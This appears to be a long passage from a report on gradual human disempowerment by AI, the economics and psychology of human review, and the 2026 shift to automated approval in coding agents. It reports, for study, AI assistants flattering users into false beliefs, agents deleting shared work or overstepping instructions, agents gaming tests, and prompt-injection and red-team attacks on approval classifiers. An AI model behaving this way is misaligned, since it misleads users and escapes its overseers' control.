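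Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about property with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose relative influence than that they can become poor. The owner in Davidson's example, who never checks on her AI, has a different problem, similar to that of a shareholder who no longer reads the accounts.

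Most people own little capital, and Davidson agrees that economic power would become highly concentrated. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the delegation forecast as a claim about humanity as a whole, but under extreme concentration, people outside the small group in charge would still lose power.

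Those people would still have votes. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote. But pensioners once paid taxes, and they live among workers who expect to grow old. No country has tested whether votes alone would protect a population that hardly anyone needed for work, taxes or defence.

Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. A well-aligned system might understand their interests better than they do and pursue them more competently, giving them more effective control. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose power, and would presumably try to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted out of human control, as would happen if each company's AI maximised that company's profits.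 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes further and treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users.

If they are right, the usual warning signs would be of limited help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews proposed indicators of lost control, including scheming, deception and self-preservation, but people could hand control to obedient systems without any of these appearing. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest building AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, so the two sides are closer than they appear. The two sides disagree about whether people would get such delegates and listen to them.

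A half-aligned world might not last. Carl Shulman argued in the comments on Christiano's post that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, while people who had lost the power to correct their AI would lose almost everything. Davidson makes a similar argument, but he also describes how such a world might persist. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, and sellers would then have little reason to offer anything else.

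Davidson thinks coordination could prevent the worst outcomes because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. They would face each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for reckless delegation. Slow change would also give them time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because any rule that reduces profit creates a reason to evade it, and countries that obey may fall behind those that don't. They therefore regard compulsory human oversight and limits on AI ownership of assets as stopgaps.

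Davidson's proposal would be difficult to enforce. One government cannot punish another for delegating too much unless it can detect the delegation, and a ministry's reliance on AI advice is much harder to observe than a missile test. Competition between armed forces makes the problem worse. People might not use the time that slow change gives them if they were growing richer throughout.

The most familiar reason for optimism is that earlier automation, such as machines for weaving and arithmetic, did not disempower the population. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of American GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century. They reply that those machines replaced narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones. A person still has to decide what to calculate with a calculator, but an AI system may be able to make that decision as well as do the calculation.

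They also present a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. If that is right, years of rising wages would not refute their forecast, so it is difficult to test early. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the deciding and supervising. The historical record cannot settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine competed for those tasks.

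### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how individuals hand their judgement to AI, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic at the time, and two of their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

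The study counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's.

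Claude had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, usually by endorsing what the user already believed. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such cases. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% in software development.

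The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent romantic messages written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back and say so.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and that group may have changed as the models improved.

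Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This weakens the hope that customers will reject AI that undermines their judgement, and supports Davidson's scenario in which flattery is profitable. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, which they often regretted, so customers may reject AI when they notice the harm it does. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

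The study is much less informative about who controls society. It covers one company's consumer product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot track how a person's dependence grows over months, let alone a government ministry's. It also defines disempowerment differently from the delegation forecast. An executive who let AI make every decision and was happy with the results might not count as disempowered, while someone who sent a regrettable message to an ex-partner would, even though he could stop using Claude the next day.

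Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the individual problem could become a social one. People who use AI will compete with people who do not before AI agents compete with people directly. If the AI users win because they are faster, but their work no longer reflects their values, competition will spread that work through the economy and culture. The study did not test this, which would require following teams at work and comparing what they produce with what their members want.

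## Why checking weakens with cost, fatigue and lost skill

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their time supervising AI systems. A firm will pay supervisors only if they catch enough mistakes, and a short calculation shows how many are enough. Research on automation, some of it decades older than today's AI, explains why supervisors tend to catch fewer mistakes as the machines improve.

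### When a check pays

Suppose an AI agent takes many similar actions, and a fraction *p* of them would each cause a loss of *L*. A checker examines every action beforehand at a cost of *c* and catches a share *d* of the harmful ones, which the firm then cancels. Without the checker, the firm expects to lose *p* × *L* per action. With the checker, it expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* and also pays *c*. The check therefore saves money when

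*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In an invented example, one action in 10,000 is harmful and costs a firm $50,000, and checking each action costs $1. Without checks, the firm expects to lose $5 per action. An alert reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful actions prevents $4 of that loss, so checking is worth the cost. A tired reviewer who catches 15% prevents only 75 cents, so the firm would save money by not checking.

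Now suppose the firm installs a program that blocks 90% of the harmful actions, which reduces the expected loss per action from $5 to 50 cents. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the program's, the tired reviewer prevents about 8 cents of that remaining loss and the alert one 40 cents. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 50 cents per action, so checking every action at $1 each would cost more than it saved, however much the firm helped its reviewers improve.

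A more reliable agent has a similar effect. The alert reviewer stops being worth $1 once fewer than one action in 40,000 is harmful. But the firm has to find out that the agent is that reliable. According to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), to be 95% confident that an error rate is below some threshold, a firm needs to check a number of cases equal to about three divided by that threshold and find no errors. Here that means checking about 120,000 actions and finding none harmful.

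The rule assumes that the checks catch every error. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a tired reviewer catches 15% of the harmful actions, the firm will record about one in 67,000. The reviewer's fatigue will then make the agent look safe enough to leave unchecked.

### Who bears the loss

Firms often bear only part of the harm they cause. If customers and strangers bear four fifths of each loss in the example, the alert reviewer saves the firm 80 cents per action instead of $4. The firm then gains 20 cents per action by dropping the check, while society as a whole loses $3.

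Liability law can correct this by raising the firm's share. If the firm bears a share *s* of the loss, it has reason to keep the check when

*s* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The alert reviewer is worth keeping once *s* exceeds a quarter. The tired reviewer prevents less than $1 of harm even when everyone's losses count, so no amount of ordinary liability would make that reviewer worth keeping. Ordinary liability would still give the firm a reason to make its reviewers more alert or find a better check.

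Aghion and Tirole mention a legal argument that a superior should pay for harm a subordinate causes if the superior had the power to intervene and the subordinate cannot afford the damages. The argument fits firms that deploy AI agents, because an agent has no money of its own. Aghion and Tirole also describe growing support among legal specialists for adjusting liability to real authority, so that directors who supervise fewer activities bear more liability. With AI agents this could backfire, because a firm could reduce its liability by giving each supervisor more agents than anyone could follow.

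Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to check. If a policy covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, checking saves the firm nothing. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging less to firms that check well, but it must then measure how many harmful actions their reviewers catch, because signed approval forms would not show this.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this kind of insurance to become a large business in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall, so firms will increasingly find it profitable to deploy systems nobody has checked. They want liability rules that make firms pay for rare, extreme losses too. These losses are the hardest to cover because a firm can't pay out more than it owns.

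Some harms come from many firms at once, with no single firm clearly to blame. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work, for example to passing tests without solving the intended problem. More diversion makes a loss to the whole economy more likely, but each firm treats that risk as beyond its influence.

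Extra verification does not necessarily make people better off in Pinter's model. When every firm verifies more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help. The model is theoretical. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameters, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion for now.

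### Watching for rare failures

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge described a problem in factories and cockpits. Designers automated a process because they considered people unreliable, then left people the tasks that could not be automated, including noticing when the automation failed and taking over. As the automation improved, operators got less practice and the cases left to them became harder.

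Noticing a failure is hard because failures are rare. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. In the invented example, a reviewer who examined one action every 30 seconds for eight hours a day would see a harmful one about once every ten working days. Making the reviewer keep a log would not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

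*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents. The user of an agent must pursue a goal while also approving the agent's steps, judging their safety and keeping track of a plan that may change. The agent produces its reasoning and results faster than the user can read them. After many requests for permission, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop attending to what they approve.

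People who check AI systems' work also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes this worse. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

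If developers treat approvals, including careless ones, as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then catch even fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but have not measured it.

Bainbridge thought part of the monitor's job was impossible. If a firm uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject. This is a serious problem for a minister reading a pensions bill drafted by AI. It matters less where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a program that must pass a good set of tests.

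### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge observed that an experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Operators who only monitor lose this skill, so in an emergency, when the task is unusually difficult, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators who only monitor also lack current knowledge of the plant. Those who controlled a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

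The first people to supervise an automated process usually learned the work by doing it, but their successors may never have done it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that people may lose the path to becoming experts when firms automate junior roles, and that AI lets people work in fields where they never had the expertise to judge the results. Catalini and colleagues add that senior staff speed this up when they record their knowledge in a form that can train AI systems.

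Evidence that AI agents cause lasting deskilling is limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither shows that anyone has permanently lost a skill, though a study of colonoscopies points more directly to deskilling among doctors. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out.

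The cost rule leaves out skill. Reviewing today's actions also keeps a reviewer able to do the work tomorrow, but *p* × *d* × *L* includes only the losses that today's check prevents. A firm could therefore be right, by its own figures, to drop each check and still end up unable to withdraw the system. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of drift.

### Why better AI reduces effort

Even people who never tire have reason to check less as AI improves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager gains (1 − *e*α)*B* from studying the options herself, where *e* is the chance that her adviser is informed and α measures how well their interests match. If she supervises *m* equally good advisers, she studies each one's work with probability *E*, up to the point where

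(1 − *e*α) × *B* = *g*′(*mE*)

Here *g*′ is the added burden of giving a little more attention, which depends on the total she already gives the advisers. If she moves from one adviser to ten and nothing else changes, her total attention stays the same and each adviser gets a tenth of it. She keeps the right to overrule all ten, but she will use it much less often, so real authority passes to the advisers. In practice, they may also work harder once they expect her to interfere less, which gives her even less reason to study their proposals.

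Urgency has a similar effect, because studying a proposal delays it and a short deadline leaves less to gain from a better choice. Aghion and Tirole also consider a manager who lets projects start and can stop them later, though stopping them causes some loss. She overrules her subordinate only when the improvement outweighs that loss. A supervisor monitoring an AI agent faces the same tradeoff, so she may let many small disagreements pass even when she notices them.

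Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an employee who works alongside an AI system. The AI knows the best option with probability *E*, and the employee decides how much effort to make. In one simple version, the AI has the final say and the employee matters only when it does not know the answer. The employee then learns enough to decide with probability 1 − *E*. If the employee and employer want the same thing, the chance of a good decision is

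*E* + (1 − *E*)²

With no AI, the chance of finding the right answer is 100%, because the employee makes a full effort. It falls to 75% with an AI that knows the answer half the time, and is still only 91% with one that knows it 90% of the time. The assumption that an unaided employee always finds the answer is extreme, but AI can reduce the employee's effort even without it. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may do better with a less reliable AI, or by giving the employee the final say, which makes effort more worthwhile.

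Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, and most received AI recommendations, whose quality Dell'Acqua varied at random and disclosed to them. An OECD survey had measured the applicants' mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgments with a correct answer. Recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort and were less accurate than those with worse AI. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Recruiters would not need to help an AI that was almost always right, so the danger is greatest with a system that is good enough to trust but still makes mistakes a person could catch.

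The reviewer's interests may also differ from the firm's. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the two separately, with a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. Checking takes effort, and the reviewer may bear almost none of the loss if a check fails. Liability can therefore lead a firm to employ reviewers without giving them any reason to check carefully.

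### What might keep reviewers effective

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies under six headings:

- *Strategic friction* makes reviewers think, for example by asking them to record a decision before they see the agent's.
- *Decision design* saves their attention for actions that need judgement and groups related actions together.
- *Behavioural monitoring* tracks signs of inattention and plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
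- *Training and exercises* include regularly doing the work without AI.
- *Workload and scheduling* covers breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- *Role design* gives the job to people with the right expertise who gain nothing from approving.

The case for these remedies is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people supervising agents. They draw on research in other settings, such as alerts in clinical software, and label some of the ideas as new proposals. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which would discourage companies from selling such systems.

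The remedies must also save at least as much as they cost. In the invented example, a firm could justify spending up to $3 per action, on top of the $1 check, to make a tired reviewer alert. Once a program blocks 90% of the harmful actions, no remedy would make it worthwhile for a person to check every action. Firms therefore have most reason to invest in reviewers where losses are large or where no program can do the checking.

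Planted errors deserve particular attention because they measure *d*, which an insurer or regulator would otherwise have to guess. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That risk seems smaller if the firm tells reviewers about the planted errors and removes them before they do harm. A little distrust might even help a reviewer who approves everything. But an employer could use the results to judge and punish staff, a misuse that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

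Bainbridge preferred to let operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene. A firm whose system almost never fails will find that expense especially hard to justify.

### Automated checkers

An automated checker can make human attention much more valuable by referring suspicious actions to a person. In the invented example, 100 of a million actions are harmful. Suppose the checker holds 1,000 actions for review, including 90 of the harmful ones. An alert reviewer who catches 80% of those prevents an average of $3,600 in losses per case reviewed, so the firm can justify spending an hour or more on each case. Together, the checker and the reviewer stop 72 harmful actions, compared with 15 for a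 tired reviewer who looks at all one million.

The firm could instead let the program block all 1,000 actions by itself. That would stop 90 harmful actions but also 910 harmless ones. If the firm loses little by blocking a harmless action, it will be tempted to remove the person.

How well a program can check work depends on the task. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), an agent can find and correct many of its own errors in software that has a set of tests, but a person must still review standard reports. Even with perfect tests, someone has to specify what the software should do.

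Using one AI system to check another is risky because both may miss the same harmful actions. If the first program misses ten such actions, a second that catches 90% independently of the first would miss about one of them, but a second built on the same model might miss all ten. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots create false confidence.

AI checkers can also become careless without getting tired. Lijo asked a Claude model to check short briefs that another AI had drafted, each containing nine financial figures. The model was told that looking up a figure would take 3 minutes and missing an error would waste 10 hours. When Lijo correctly told it that 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure, it let no errors through. When Lijo falsely told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

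The reviewer corrected every error it looked up, so the false figure did harm only by making it check less. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. This was a small experiment with one model and planted errors, but it shows that whoever tells an automated checker how reliable an agent is can determine how much of that agent's work it checks.

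An automated checker extends human oversight when people decide what it looks for, understand the cases it refers to them and can tell whether it still works. Planting errors is a better way to test it than reviewing random actions. In the example, a reviewer would have to examine about 100,000 of the actions it let through to find one harmful action, on average, but could plant 100 errors and quickly see whether it still caught about 90. The checker replaces human oversight when its verdict is final and people can judge its performance only from its own reports.

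## How coding agents went from human to automated approval

During 2026, automated checkers took over most approvals in coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. The change is easiest to follow in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic published figures as it happened.

### Exceptions, an option and a new default

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before writing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but it prevented users from giving the agent a large task and walking away.

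Many users made their own exceptions to the approval requirement. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Some 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

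These exceptions resemble the small handovers in the delegation forecast. Each user removed a nuisance, and nobody decided that coding agents in general should run without approval.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a program approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. At first it was an option for customers on one business plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, though users could still choose manual approval. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week. A new user who kept the default settings would have approved each command in July but almost none in September.

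### What experienced users did

A month before auto mode appeared, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) described how people's supervision changed with experience. New users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

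Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, the change Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But users did not always interrupt to correct Claude. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input. The study counts how often users stepped in, so it cannot show how many errors they missed.

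Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". For comparison, it cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR's figure measures task difficulty, while the 45 minutes measure running time. If the gap is real, people could delegate much more without any further progress in AI.

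The study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

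Anthropic used these findings to advise governments against requiring a person to approve every action. The company sells agents and would benefit if governments took the advice.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
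2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. A separate language model, the classifier, examines everything else, including most commands and requests to outside services. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it considers the action again at greater length before deciding finally.

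The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, because they could contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection).

More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, sending private data elsewhere, switching off logs and bypassing code review. The user must also have authorised an action, even if it serves their goal. One Anthropic employee asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project). The agent began deleting them from the shared copy, though the employee may have meant only those on their own computer. Auto mode should now block such a deletion.

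When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if there is no user to ask.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode was "arguably a regression".

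Users and their employers can change what auto mode trusts and blocks, but Anthropic writes the defaults and the instructions for interpreting them. Park's argument about real authority applies here because a user who accepts the defaults hands decisions about acceptable risk partly to a program and partly to the people at Anthropic who designed it.

### The trial of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode's decisions with people's decisions on the same commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

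| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were even less likely to catch the commands that needed a second check. Under the cost rule for checks, adding reviewers this inattentive to auto mode would rarely be worthwhile.

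The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. Research on monitoring would predict this decline.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But when Claude presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39% of them. A plan is easier to judge than a command such as a long string of file operations, and rejecting it early saves work. People still seem to judge what the agent should do, even where they have stopped judging each step. However, some rejections may reflect taste more than safety, and a sound plan can still include a dangerous command.

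The trial has several weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they did not risk losing their own files or their employer's data. Programmers protecting a live system might be more careful. The trial also used dangerous commands that people had planted rather than ones Claude had proposed. A classifier built on a Claude model might share the agent's blind spots, and planted commands would not reveal this. The earlier test on 52 real actions provides better evidence on this point, but it is too small to settle the question.

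The trial also used a poor form of human review. Nobody trained the testers to spot dangerous commands, told them when they had missed one, or limited how many requests they saw. The trial is good evidence against asking people to approve a stream of commands, but it provides little evidence about what rested, trained reviewers could do with a few difficult cases.

Anthropic's evidence from real sessions also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

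Two outside organisations tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode initially missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so most of the protection in that test came from the models.

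*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) is a programmer's blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack that he thinks auto mode might not stop, in which a software package's testing instructions include installing a second, malicious package. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he prefers to run agents where they cannot reach anything that would let them do harm.

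### The same change at OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on restricting access. It normally works in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can edit certain files and run commands but cannot freely use the network. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff also disliked these requests. A sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person's settings let Codex start more copies of itself with no checks.

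In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, an option that sends Codex's approval requests to a second AI agent. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask a person about the other three. With manual approval, it would have asked a person about all 720.

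The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. OpenAI's testers also misled it into approving requests it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its aims, which could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

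Trajectory Labs also ran its prompt injections against Codex. They succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI adds limits that its individual employees cannot override. OpenAI (2026) describes a list of permitted websites, a ban on running Codex outside sandbox mode, and detailed logs. When a security alert involves Codex, another AI agent reads the logs and reports to the human security team. People set the boundaries and examine unusual cases, but they depend on AI systems to approve actions and explain what went wrong.

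Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, has made a similar reviewer the default for new users. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. All three companies cite approval fatigue as a reason for the change.

### Reviewing the finished code

Even if nobody approves an agent's individual commands, a colleague can still review the code before it becomes part of a product. Programmers submit a proposed change as a "pull request", which other people can comment on, approve or reject. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests than those who do not, so these customers have more changes for people or software to review.

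*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a software company after its chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

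The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%, so these approvals made up a larger part of human review.

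People did more careful reviewing in total, but the volume of code grew much faster. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and because there were more reviewers, the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by roughly two thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This supports the view that automated review can safely replace some human review, but the evidence is limited. A change is reversed only if someone notices a problem, and neither measure captures code that works now but that nobody will understand later. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may change more slowly.

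Reviewers still engaged with AI-written code when they got to it, and the main problem was how much of it there was. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They received slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use got a formal review from another person, and that rate hardly changed after agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, although the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. For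 people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than others', at about 50%, before agents were in use, so agents account for only part of the difference.

Some companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM, a software company, instructing its agents that people must not review the code. Other developers quoted in the paper insist that a person should make the final decision to accept a change, or at least review the most important parts.

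### Bringing human approval back

If companies reliably restored human checks after failures, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that errors keep people in control. Amazon is the best-known test case, but the facts are disputed.

In December 2025, a failure interrupted an Amazon cloud service that customers use to track their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, according to GeekWire's summary of the report. The Stack repeats a senior employee's comment that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". Amazon blamed an employee's wrongly configured access rights and argued that any tool could have caused the same failure, but it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. It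 did not specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

More failures followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon denied introducing this requirement. It said that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page.

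Amazon did add some checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems. These reports are consistent with Amazon's denial if the checks applied to all changes to critical systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

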